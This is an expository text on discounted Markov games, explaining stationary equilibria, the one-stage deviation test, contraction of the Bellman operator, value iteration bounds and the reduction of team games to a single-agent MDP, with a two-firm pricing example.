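# Stationary equilibria in discounted Markov games: when they exist and how fixed-point arguments prove it

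## Discounted Markov games and stationary strategies

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players who act in stages while their situation changes. At each stage the game is in some state, such as the condition of a market or the size of a fish stock. The players see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and joint action determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. In a discounted Markov game, rewards count for less the later they come.

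Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists applications in advertising, pricing and fisheries, and *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers* adds one in agriculture. With a single player, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of one decision-maker in a changing environment. With a single state, it is a repeated game, in which the same players play the same one-off game repeatedly.

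The central existence question is whether these games always have a stationary equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player follows a rule that depends only on the current state, and no player gains by switching to any other strategy.

### The model

A finite discounted Markov game consists of

- players $i = 1, \dots, n$;
- a finite set $S$ of states;
- for each player $i$ and state $s$, a finite set $A_i(s)$ of actions, a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ being one action from each player;
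- a reward $r_i(s,a)$ for each player, state and joint action;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ after joint action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

Play starts in some state $s_0$ at date 0 and never ends. Player $i$ tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t).$$

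If no reward exceeds $M$ in size, this total never exceeds $M/(1-\gamma)$ in size, so it is always finite.

Conventions differ. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, multiply the total by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the same scale as a single reward. Sorin does the same in *Discounted Stochastic Games* and writes $\lambda$ for $1-\gamma$. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, uses no discounting, but the game stops after each stage with at least some fixed positive probability. This is nearly equivalent to discounting, because a game that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every stage gives the same expected totals as one that continues forever with discount factor $\gamma$.

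The motivating case in Fink's *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (1964) is a market where firms compete period after period. The game they face in each period depends, with some randomness, on the previous game and their actions in it. A version with two states is enough for most purposes.

Two firms sell in a market that is either healthy or in a slump. In a healthy market, each firm either holds its price or cuts it. If both hold, each earns 4. If only one cuts, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both cut, each earns 2. The market stays healthy if both hold and falls into a slump if either cuts. In a slump, the firms have nothing to decide. Each earns 1, and the market recovers with probability ½ each period. Let $\gamma$ be ½ unless stated otherwise.

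### What a strategy may depend on

A history is the record of all states and joint actions so far, ending with the current state. A history-dependent strategy, the most general kind, assigns a probability distribution over actions to every history. "Hold until the rival cuts, then cut forever" is an example. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state and possibly the date. A stationary strategy depends on the current state alone, and $x_i(a_i \mid s)$ denotes the probability that player $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$.

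A stationary strategy for one of the firms is a single number, the probability of holding in a healthy market. A Markov strategy is a sequence of such numbers, one per period. A history-dependent strategy needs a number for every history that leads to a healthy market. If play begins in a healthy market, 4,240 distinct histories lead to a healthy market in the tenth period alone.

Players lose little by ignoring the date when the horizon is infinite, because the time left is always the same. In a game with a fixed last stage, good play depends on how much time is left, so stationary strategies are typically not optimal (Farina, 2024, *Markov (aka stochastic) games*).

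When all players use stationary strategies, each has a value function $v_i$, the expected total from every starting state. It satisfies

$$v_i(s) = \sum_a x(a \mid s)\Bigl( r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_i(s') \Bigr),$$

where $x(a \mid s)$ is the product of the players' separate probabilities. This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. In matrix form it reads $(I - \gamma P_x)v_i = r_x$, where $P_x$ and $r_x$ hold the average transitions and rewards under $x$. Each row of $P_x$ sums to 1, so in each row of $I - \gamma P_x$ the diagonal entry exceeds the combined size of the others by $1-\gamma$. A matrix with that property is invertible. The values therefore exist, are unique, and vary continuously with the strategies.

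If both firms always hold, a healthy market is worth $4/(1-\tfrac12) = 8$ to each. A slump is worth 4, since $4 = 1 + \tfrac12(\tfrac12 \cdot 8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4)$. If both always cut, the values drop to 3.2 and 2.4.

### Equilibrium from one state and from every state

A profile of strategies is a Nash equilibrium from a starting state $s$ if no player can raise its expected total from $s$ by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Takahashi distinguished this from the stronger requirement that the profile be an equilibrium from every starting state. Hansen and Nie make the same distinction and allow deviations to any history-dependent strategy.

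The weaker notion allows empty threats. Suppose a firm in a slump could also dump stock, which would reduce its own payoff and its rival's by 1 each. Let both firms hold in a healthy market and dump in a slump. Starting from a healthy market, this is a Nash equilibrium, because the slump never comes and neither firm ever has to dump. Starting from a slump, it is not an equilibrium, because either firm would gain 1 per period by not dumping. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) makes the same distinction between "non-perfect" and "perfect" equilibria, for a looser kind of equilibrium in which a common device draws all players' actions.

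A stationary equilibrium is a profile of stationary strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every state, against all deviations, including history-dependent ones. Economists call this a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium. It contains no empty threats after any history, because the game that remains is the same as the game started from the current state. A history-dependent profile, however, can be a Nash equilibrium from every starting state and still include threats that a player would not want to carry out later in the game.

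### Why ask for stationarity

The main argument for stationary strategies, given in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2017), is that subgames starting in the same state are strategically equivalent. Players face the same choices and future payoffs, so earlier events give them no material reason to act differently.

Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, make a fuller case for Markov strategies. Strategies that depend only on payoff-relevant facts are the simplest ones consistent with rationality, and they reflect the idea that "bygones are bygones". Restricting attention to them also leaves fewer equilibria, which sharpens predictions, and fewer parameters for an econometrician to estimate. Maskin and Tirole also address the problem that a tiny change in payoffs can make every detail of the past payoff-relevant, so that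 the restriction rules out nothing. They respond that, for generic games, the slightly changed game still has an almost-Markov equilibrium close to the original one.

Ariel Rubinstein objected that the stationarity assumption makes beliefs oddly rigid, even though it keeps behaviour simple. If a bargainer whose stationary rule is to demand half instead demands 60 per cent for 17 rounds, the other side must still expect a demand for half in round 18. Maskin and Tirole reply that Rubinstein is describing players who are unsure of each other's preferences, a case that calls for an equilibrium concept in which beliefs update. That seems right as far as it goes, but when preferences are common knowledge, the other side still has to treat each of the 17 demands for 60 per cent as a mistake.

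The more serious drawback is that stationary strategies rule out punishments. If the market never slumps, the firms play the healthy-market game in every period, which is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cutting earns more than holding whatever the rival does (5 against 4 if the rival holds, 2 against 0 if it cuts), and if the rival's strategy is stationary, a cut today doesn't affect what the rival does tomorrow. The only stationary equilibrium is therefore for both firms always to cut, and each earns a total of 4.

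Now suppose both firms play tit-for-tat, holding in the first period and then copying the rival's last move. They hold for ever and earn 8 each. A firm that cuts for ever against tit-for-tat gets 5 once and 2 from then on, a discounted total of 7. One that alternates between cutting and holding gets about 6.7. Tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium at $\gamma = \tfrac12$, and it remains one down to $\gamma = \tfrac13$, below which cutting for ever earns more. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) uses the same contrast to argue for strategies with a short memory.

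Folk theorems extend the point to a wide range of payoffs that future punishment can sustain. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) traces them to Friedman's work of 1971. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites Press and Dyson's result that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does.

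With the slump back in the model, the firms can hold their prices without any memory, because the state itself provides the punishment. A firm that cuts its price earns 5 now and then faces a slump worth 4, for a total of $5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 7$, which is less than the 8 it could have had. How much is lost by restricting attention to stationary strategies therefore depends on what the modeller includes in the state. He and Sun study a duopoly in which last period's prices are part of the state, so a rule that reacts to those prices counts as stationary. Zhu and Lin likewise include the last $K$ rounds in the state to study strategies with $K$ rounds of memory.

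### The problem facing one player

Suppose every player except $i$ has settled on a stationary strategy. Player $i$ then faces an MDP, as Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, points out. The others have become part of the environment, and their randomness simply averages into the rewards and transitions:

$$\tilde r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} x_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}), \qquad \tilde P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} x_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

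Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone but $i$, and $x_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that they choose them.

Suppose the rival firm holds with probability 5/6 whenever the market is healthy. The other firm then faces a one-player problem. Holding earns 10/3 on average and keeps the market healthy with probability 5/6, while cutting earns 4.5 on average and always causes a slump. With these numbers the two choices tie, and either way a healthy market is worth 6.2 and a slump 3.4.

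An MDP always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and Bellman updates converge to its value function because they are contractions. A player whose opponents use stationary strategies faces an MDP, and so loses nothing by using a stationary strategy too. Memory is useful only against opponents who react to the past. This does not prove that a stationary equilibrium exists, because each player's MDP depends on the other players' strategies, which in turn depend on that player's strategy.

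### The one-shot game at a state

Shapley's device for cutting into this circle was to replace the entire future by a number for each state. Given a value function $v_i$ for each player, the one-shot game at state $s$ is the single-stage game in which joint action $a$ pays player $i$

$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_i(s').$$

The players play once, collect the current reward plus the discounted expected value of wherever they land, and stop. The game changes with the values one feeds into it, as the healthy market shows:

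| Own action, rival's action | Reward now | One-shot payoff, values when both always hold (8 and 4) | One-shot payoff, values when both always cut (3.2 and 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold, hold | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| cut, hold | 5 | 7 | 6.2 |
| hold, cut | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| cut, cut | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |

Holding is the best response to a rival who holds when the values come from holding. The values from cutting make the game a prisoner's dilemma again, so cutting is the best response to any action.

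### The one-stage test

Checking a stationary profile against every history-dependent deviation looks hopeless, but one stage at a time is enough. Sorin proves the following.

*Let $x$ be a stationary profile with value functions $v_i$. If at every state $s$ the actions that $x$ prescribes form a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game with payoffs $Q_i(s,\cdot)$, then $x$ is a stationary equilibrium.*

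For the proof, let player $i$ switch to any strategy $\sigma_i$ at all while the others keep to $x$, and take any history up to date $t$ that ends in state $s_t$. However complicated $\sigma_i$ is, after that history it prescribes some distribution over actions at $s_t$, which is one possible move in the one-shot game there. The others play $x_{-i}$. By the equations for the value function, $x$ itself gives player $i$ exactly $v_i(s_t)$ in that game. Since $x$ is an equilibrium of it, no other move gives more:

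$$\mathbb{E}\bigl( r_i(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, v_i(s_{t+1}) \,\big|\, \text{history} \bigr) \le v_i(s_t).$$

Now average over histories, multiply by $\gamma^t$ and move the future value to the right-hand side:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(\gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\bigr) \le \mathbb{E}\bigl(\gamma^t v_i(s_t)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}\bigl(\gamma^{t+1} v_i(s_{t+1})\bigr).$$

Add these inequalities for $t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$. On the right each subtracted term cancels the first term of the next line, which leaves

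$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr) \le v_i(s_0) - \gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}\bigl(v_i(s_T)\bigr).$$

The values are bounded, so the last term vanishes as $T$ grows. The deviation therefore earns player $i$ at most $v_i(s_0)$, the payoff from not deviating. Since $s_0$ was arbitrary, this completes the proof.

The converse is easier to prove. If player $i$ could gain in the one-shot game at some state $s$, then in the full game starting from $s$ it could gain by making that change at the first stage and returning to $x$ afterwards. So $x$ is an equilibrium exactly when no player can gain in the one-shot game at any state. Fink defines equilibrium by this one-stage condition, while Takahashi starts from deviations in the whole game, though only stationary ones, and applies the one-stage inequality repeatedly to cover them.

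The final step uses discounting. If a player gets 1 for continuing forever and 0 for stopping at any point, the plan "stop at every opportunity" passes every one-stage check, since continuing once and then stopping still yields 0. Yet continuing forever is better. Discounted rewards cannot produce such a payoff, because events after a late enough date barely change the total. *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) observes that the usual proofs for infinite games assume a continuity of payoffs that amounts to discounting beyond some horizon.

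The argument also works with small errors. If no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating in any one-shot game, then no player can gain more than $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating in the full game. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $100\varepsilon$, which matters when computing approximate equilibria.

The table shows that always holding and always cutting are both stationary equilibria. Holding with probability 5/6 is another, since it makes the rival indifferent. The example therefore has at least three stationary equilibria, worth 8, 3.2 and 6.2 respectively in a healthy market. With a general $\gamma$ in place of ½, always holding is an equilibrium only when the players are patient enough, with $\gamma$ at least 2/7.

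### Why existence is not obvious

Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has an equilibrium, possibly a randomised one. In a Markov game, even one with two states and two actions, a pure strategy assigns an action to every history, and there are infinitely many histories. As Zhu and Lin note, the strategy space is therefore infinite, so Nash's theorem does not apply directly.

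Mixing over pure stationary strategies differs from randomising afresh each period. There are finitely many pure stationary strategies, so if each firm could choose only between "always hold" and "always cut", Nash's theorem would supply an equilibrium of that two-by-two game. But a firm that mixed in this game would randomise only once, before play starts, and its rival would know the result after one healthy period and could exploit it. A firm that holds with probability 5/6 afresh each period remains equally hard to predict throughout. Zhu and Lin show that a one-time mixture may match no single constant-memory strategy, and that the best reply to it may need unbounded memory.

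A further difficulty in working directly with stationary probabilities is that a player's expected payoff is generally not linear in its own probabilities. It is linear in a finite one-off game, and the standard proofs of Nash's theorem rely on that. For example, against a rival who always holds, a firm starting in a healthy market gets 8 if it always holds and 6.8 if it always cuts. If it holds half the time, it gets 7.25, which is less than the midpoint of 7.4. The payoff is not linear because the firm's probabilities affect which state the game moves to next, and therefore how often those probabilities are used again.

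In the one-shot game, a player's payoff is again linear in its own probabilities, because the continuation values stay fixed while the player varies those probabilities at one state. But the continuation values depend on the strategy profile, so the profile must be an equilibrium of one-shot games that it determines itself. A stationary equilibrium is a fixed point of this circular relation, and in 1964 Fink and Takahashi proved that every finite discounted game has one.

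## Repeated Bellman updates in a one-player problem, and when their limit points are fixed points

With a single player, a stationary equilibrium is a stationary policy that is optimal from every state ("policy" is the usual word for a strategy in an MDP). Values and strategies still depend on each other, but one can solve for them with a simple method called value iteration, which starts with a guess of the value of every state and repeatedly improves it by looking one stage ahead. Loff and Skomra (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration*, trace this method to Bellman's work of 1957 and note that Shapley's 1953 proof for two opposed players rests on the same idea.

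### The Bellman operator

One round of improvement turns a list of values $v$ into a new list $Tv$, where

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_{a}\Bigl( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Bigr).$$

This is the player's best payoff in the one-shot game that $v$ defines at $s$. For two opposed players, the minimax value of that game replaces the maximum. If $v$ is zero at every state, $n$ updates give the optimal value of the problem that stops after $n$ stages. *CertRL* (2020) proves this in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

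Take the two firms again, with $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and a rival who always holds its price. If a healthy market is worth $h$ and a slump $l$, then

$$T(h,l) = \bigl(\max\{4 + \tfrac12 h,\; 5 + \tfrac12 l\},\; 1 + \tfrac14 h + \tfrac14 l\bigr).$$

Starting from $(0,0)$, the updates give $(5,1)$, $(6.5, 2.5)$, $(7.25, 3.25)$, $(7.625, 3.625)$ and so on towards $(8,4)$. In the first update the firm does best by cutting, because with one stage left a slump costs it nothing. From the second update on, holding is best. Both values are 3 too low after the first update, and each later update halves the error.

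That halving is no accident of the example. Measure the distance between two lists of values by their largest difference, $\|v-w\| = \max_s |v(s)-w(s)|$. Then for all $v$ and $w$

$$\|Tv - Tw\| \le \gamma\, \|v-w\|.$$

For the proof, write $d$ for $\|v-w\|$, so that $v(s') \le w(s') + d$ at every state. The transition probabilities sum to 1, so the average of $v$ over next states exceeds the average of $w$ by at most $d$. For every action $a$, therefore,

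$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \;\le\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') + \gamma d \;\le\; (Tw)(s) + \gamma d.$$

This holds for every action, including the best one, so $(Tv)(s) \le (Tw)(s) + \gamma d$. Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives $(Tw)(s) \le (Tv)(s) + \gamma d$, which completes the proof.

The Bellman operator is a contraction when distance is the largest difference in value at any state, but it can fail to be one in Euclidean distance. Suppose there are two states and both lead to the first. Raising the first state's value by 1 raises both updated values by $\gamma$. The largest difference shrinks from 1 to $\gamma$, but the Euclidean distance goes from 1 to $\gamma\sqrt2$, which is about 1.27 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

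### Banach's theorem and the error bound

*Let $T$ map $\mathbb{R}^m$ to itself and satisfy $\|Tv-Tw\| \le \gamma\|v-w\|$ for all $v$ and $w$, with $\gamma < 1$. Then $T$ has exactly one fixed point $v^*$, and the iterates $v_{n+1} = Tv_n$ converge to it from every starting point $v_0$.*

Each update shrinks the gap between successive iterates by at least the factor $\gamma$, so $\|v_{n+1}-v_n\| \le \gamma^n \|v_1-v_0\|$. Adding up the gaps from step $n$ to any later step $k$ gives

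$$\|v_k - v_n\| \le (\gamma^n + \gamma^{n+1} + \cdots)\,\|v_1-v_0\| = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\|v_1-v_0\|.$$

The iterates $v_n$ form a Cauchy sequence, so they converge to a limit $v^*$ in $\mathbb{R}^m$. $T$ is continuous because it is a contraction, so $Tv_n$ converges to $Tv^*$. But $Tv_n = v_{n+1}$, which converges to $v^*$, so $Tv^* = v^*$. If $w$ is also a fixed point, then $\|v^*-w\| = \|Tv^*-Tw\| \le \gamma\|v^*-w\|$, and since $\gamma < 1$, $w = v^*$.

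The theorem holds in any complete metric space, meaning one where every sequence whose terms eventually all lie arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. Bounded value functions on an infinite set of states form such a space, so the method can also apply beyond finite problems.

The same proof yields two error bounds. Letting $k$ go to infinity gives the left one, and treating $v_n$ as a fresh starting point gives the right one:

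$$\|v^*-v_n\| \le \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\|v_1-v_0\|, \qquad \|v^*-v_n\| \le \frac{\|Tv_n-v_n\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

One can compute the left bound before the updates start and the right bound as they run. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses the right bound as a stopping rule. Stopping once an update changes no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ gives the values to within $\varepsilon$.

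The smallest possible case has one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the operator is $T(v) = 1 + 0.9v$, and its fixed point is 10. Starting from 0, the iterates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and in general $10(1-0.9^n)$. The error is $10 \cdot 0.9^n$, which equals the left bound. It is 0.0106 after 65 updates and falls below 0.01 at the 66th. Grand-Clément's general formula for the number of updates gives 70 rather than 66 because it simplifies a logarithm. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the fixed point is 100 and the same accuracy takes 917 updates.

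### The fixed point is the optimal value

So far $v^*$ is only the solution of an equation. To connect it with the game, let $\pi$ be a policy that picks, at each state, an action attaining the maximum in $(Tv^*)(s)$. Because $Tv^* = v^*$,

$$v^*(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, v^*(s').$$

These are the linear equations for the value function of $\pi$, and they have only one solution, so $v^*$ is the value function of $\pi$. By construction, the player cannot gain at any state by changing one action and then following $\pi$. The one-stage test of the previous section, applied to a single player, then shows that no strategy does better than $\pi$, even if it depends on the history. Hence $v^*$ is the optimal value from every state, and it is attained by $\pi$, which depends only on the state and never randomises.

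*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) credits this result to Howard's work of 1960. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) contains a machine-checked proof that the optimal value is the unique fixed point, and that a stationary deterministic policy attains it if each state has finitely many actions.

Other policies can be optimal too. A stationary policy is optimal from every state exactly when, at each state, it puts all its probability on actions that attain the maximum. This is because its value function must be $v^*$, and an average of several payoffs equals the largest of them only if every payoff with positive weight is the largest. Mixing two optimal stationary policies state by state therefore gives another, so the set of optimal stationary policies is convex. Kakutani's theorem, on which existence proofs for several players rely,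 requires this kind of convexity.

Policies that are optimal from a single starting state need not form a convex set. In an example of Grand-Clément's, the player goes left with action 1 or right with action 2, then chooses between an exit with a reward and one without. Action 1 leads to the reward on the left, and action 2 leads to it on the right. Always playing action 1 therefore earns the reward, as does always playing action 2, although each policy would choose the wrong exit on the side it never visits. A player who tosses a fair coin at every state can visit either side and reaches the wrong exit half the time.

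### When a limit point is a fixed point

Not every operator in the theory of Markov games is a contraction. For a general continuous map $f$ on a finite-dimensional space, if the sequence $x_{n+1} = f(x_n)$ is bounded, it has a limit point by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, but that point need not solve $f(x) = x$.

When a map is applied repeatedly, a limit point of the resulting sequence need not be a fixed point of the map. For example, let $f(x) = 1-x$ and start from 0. The sequence alternates between 0 and 1, so its limit points are 0 and 1, but the only fixed point of $f$ is ½.

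Suppose some subsequence $x_{n_k}$ converges to $x$. Since $f$ is continuous, the next terms $x_{n_k+1} = f(x_{n_k})$ converge to $f(x)$. So $f(x)$ is also a limit point, but it may differ from $x$, as in the example, where $f$ swaps the two limit points. Either of two conditions ensures that $x_{n_k}$ and $x_{n_k+1}$ have the same limit, which makes $x$ a fixed point.

*If the whole sequence converges to $x$, then $x$ is a fixed point.* The shifted sequence $x_{n+1} = f(x_n)$ also converges to $x$, and by continuity it converges to $f(x)$. Limits are unique, so $f(x) = x$.

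*If the gaps $\|x_{n+1}-x_n\|$ go to zero, then every limit point is a fixed point.* Let $x_{n_k}$ converge to $x$. The next terms $x_{n_k+1}$ converge to $f(x)$. They also converge to $x$ because the gaps go to zero, so $f(x) = x$.

*Proof mining in metric fixed point theory and ergodic theory* (2009) credits Browder and Petryshyn with formally introducing the condition that the gaps go to zero, under the name asymptotic regularity. For a bounded sequence, the condition is also necessary for every limit point to be a fixed point. If infinitely many gaps were larger than some positive number, the terms before those gaps would have a limit point $x$, and $f(x)$ would be at least that far from $x$.

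However, the sequence can fail to converge even when the gaps between successive terms shrink to zero. Consider a map on the flat ring between radius ½ and radius 1 that moves a point at distance $d$ from the outer edge to distance $d - d^2$ and turns it by an angle $d$. If the point starts inside the outer edge, $d$ is roughly $1/n$ after $n$ steps, so the steps shrink to zero. The total angle turned grows like $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$, which diverges, so the point keeps circling. Every point of the outer edge is a limit point and a fixed point, as the result requires, but the sequence does not converge.

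Averaging can make the gaps shrink where plain iteration does not. If $f$ maps a bounded convex set into itself and never increases distances, the gaps go to zero under the damped rule $x_{n+1} = \tfrac12 x_n + \tfrac12 f(x_n)$. For $f(x) = 1-x$, this rule reaches ½ at the first step. *Proof mining* credits a version of the theorem with fixed weights to Edelstein and O'Brien, and one with changing weights to Ishikawa. Requiring that $f$ never increase distances is weaker than requiring a contraction, but it is still restrictive.

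### What goes wrong at γ = 1

Without discounting, the contraction proof shows only that $T$ never increases distances, not that it shrinks them. This weaker property does not guarantee any of the conclusions of Banach's theorem.

One state with reward 1 now gives $T(v) = v + 1$, which has no fixed point. The iterates from 0 are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which grow without bound and have no limit point. Setting the reward to 0 gives $T(v) = v$, so every number is a fixed point. Two states that lead to each other with no rewards give $T(v_A, v_B) = (v_B, v_A)$. Starting from $(1,0)$, the iterates alternate between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for ever, so a decision problem can cycle in the same way as the map $1-x$.

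*Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (Baldan, Gurke and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the updates converge to the wrong values. From state $A$ the player can leave and collect 2, or move to state $B$ for no reward. From $B$ the player can only return to $A$. Without discounting, the correct value of both states is 2, but if both estimates start at 3, every update leaves them there. Any common value of at least 2 is a fixed point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimates fall from $(3,3)$ to $(2.7, 2.7)$ after one update and reach the correct values, $(2, 1.8)$, after five.

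Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, called the undiscounted problem "substantially more difficult" and treated it as the limit of discounted ones. It is easier when every policy leads from every state to a final state with positive probability. Some fixed number of updates taken together is then a contraction, as Baldan and colleagues note, so there is still a unique fixed point. This condition is close to Takahashi's assumption that the game may stop after every stage, except that here stopping may become possible only after several stages.

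### From values to policies

Value iteration produces values, whereas the player needs a policy. The natural choice after $n$ updates is a greedy one, which picks at each state an action attaining the maximum in $(Tv_n)(s)$. For any stationary policy $\pi$, let $T_\pi$ be the operator that follows $\pi$ for one stage instead of maximising:

$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Bigl( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Bigr).$$

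The same proof shows that $T_\pi$ is a contraction, and the fixed point of $T_\pi$ is the value function $v_\pi$. A policy $\pi$ is greedy for $v$ when $T_\pi v = Tv$.

How much can a greedy policy lose? Let $\delta = \|Tv - v\|$ be the size of the last update. The operators $T$ and $T_\pi$ move $v$ to the same place, so by the right-hand error bound both $v^*$ and $v_\pi$ lie within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $v$. One more application of each operator puts both within $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $Tv$, and the greedy policy therefore loses at most

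$$\|v^* - v_\pi\| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta.$$

Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) prove the corresponding bound for two opposed players in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*. This direct bound is tighter than one obtained in two steps, by bounding the error in the values and then the loss from that error. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the two-step method bounds the loss by 0.18, while the direct method bounds it by 0.018.

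A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) bounds the number of updates needed to find an exactly optimal one. The bound is polynomial in the number of states and actions, the length of the numbers that describe the problem, and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The length of the numbers can't be dropped from the bound. Suppose a player can take a lump sum now, or wait one stage and then receive 1 per stage for ever. At $\gamma = \tfrac12$ waiting is worth 1, but after $j$ updates from zero its estimated worth is $1 - 2^{-j}$. The greedy policy therefore takes a lump sum of 0.999 until $j = 10$, and one of 0.999999 until $j = 20$.

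*The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) uses this structure with several lump sums, chosen so that the number of updates needed to find an exactly optimal policy grows exponentially with the number of actions. But value iteration is strongly polynomial when the policy need only be nearly optimal, according to *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020).

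The general fact behind these examples is a statement about limit points, and this time the limit points can be trusted.

*Let $v_n$ converge to $v^*$, and let $\pi_n$ be greedy for $v_n$. Then every limit point of the policies $\pi_n$ is an optimal stationary policy.*

Suppose a subsequence $\pi_{n_k}$ converges to $\pi$, meaning that the probability of each action at each state converges. Since $T_\pi v$ involves only sums and products of probabilities and values, it is jointly continuous in $\pi$ and $v$. Taking the limit of $T_{\pi_{n_k}} v_{n_k} = T v_{n_k}$ gives $T_\pi v^* = T v^* = v^*$. So $v^*$ is the fixed point of $T_\pi$, which means that $\pi$ earns the optimal value from every state.

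When the greedy policies are deterministic, a limit point is a policy that recurs infinitely often. Every suboptimal policy therefore appears only finitely many times, and after some update the greedy policy is always optimal.

Feinberg and Lewis (2015), in *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version for infinitely many states and unbounded costs, where the contraction argument does not apply. They instead use the fact that, when costs are nonnegative, the minimum $n$-stage cost increases with $n$ and converges to the minimum infinite-horizon cost. They apply the result to a warehouse that pays a fixed charge for each order. The optimal rule is to wait until stock falls below one threshold and then order up to another, and limit points of the finite-horizon thresholds are optimal for the infinite horizon.

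The policies may never settle. Suppose a third state lets the player move to either $A$ or $B$, the two states that lead to each other without reward. Every state is worth 0. But if the estimates for $A$ and $B$ start at 1 and 0, they become 0 and $\gamma$, then $\gamma^2$ and 0, and the greedy choice at the third state switches between $A$ and $B$ at every update. The switching does no harm, because the values converge and both choices are optimal. In games with general payoffs, the values can cycle as well, and the proof above then lacks the $v^*$ it needs. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2006) gives a two-state example.

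## Players who share one objective: reduction to a one-player problem

The easiest games with several players are those in which everyone receives the same reward at every stage. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, call such a game a team if the players also have the same discount factor. A team always has a stationary equilibrium. To find one, we can solve the MDP of a single agent who controls all the players, then give each player its part of the solution.

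### The joint-action MDP

*Let all players have the same reward function $r$ and the same discount factor $\gamma$, and let all of them observe the state. Then the game has a stationary equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and from every state it gives the players the highest total that any joint behaviour could give them.*

The imaginary agent faces the joint-action MDP, which has the same states as the game. Its action in state $s$ is a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which earns $r(s,a)$ and leads to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The Bellman operator of this MDP takes the maximum over joint actions, and the optimal value $v^*$ is its fixed point. As in any MDP, a policy that attains this maximum at $v^*$ in every state earns $v^*(s)$ from each state $s$. If $a^*(s)$ is the joint action that such a policy takes in state $s$, and each player $i$ always plays its own component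 $a^*_i(s)$, then the players together do what the single agent would do, so each of them earns $v^*(s)$.

Suppose player $i$ switches to any other strategy, possibly randomized or history-dependent, while the others keep to their components. After every history, the players' strategies give a probability distribution over joint actions. The single agent could have chosen the same distribution after that history, so the resulting joint play is one of the single agent's policies and earns at most $v^*(s)$. Since all players receive the same total, player $i$ does not gain by switching.

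It matters that the chosen policy is deterministic, because a deterministic policy always splits into one rule per player. The single agent might also have an optimal policy that tosses one coin and moves all the players left or all of them right, but players who randomise separately cannot reproduce it.

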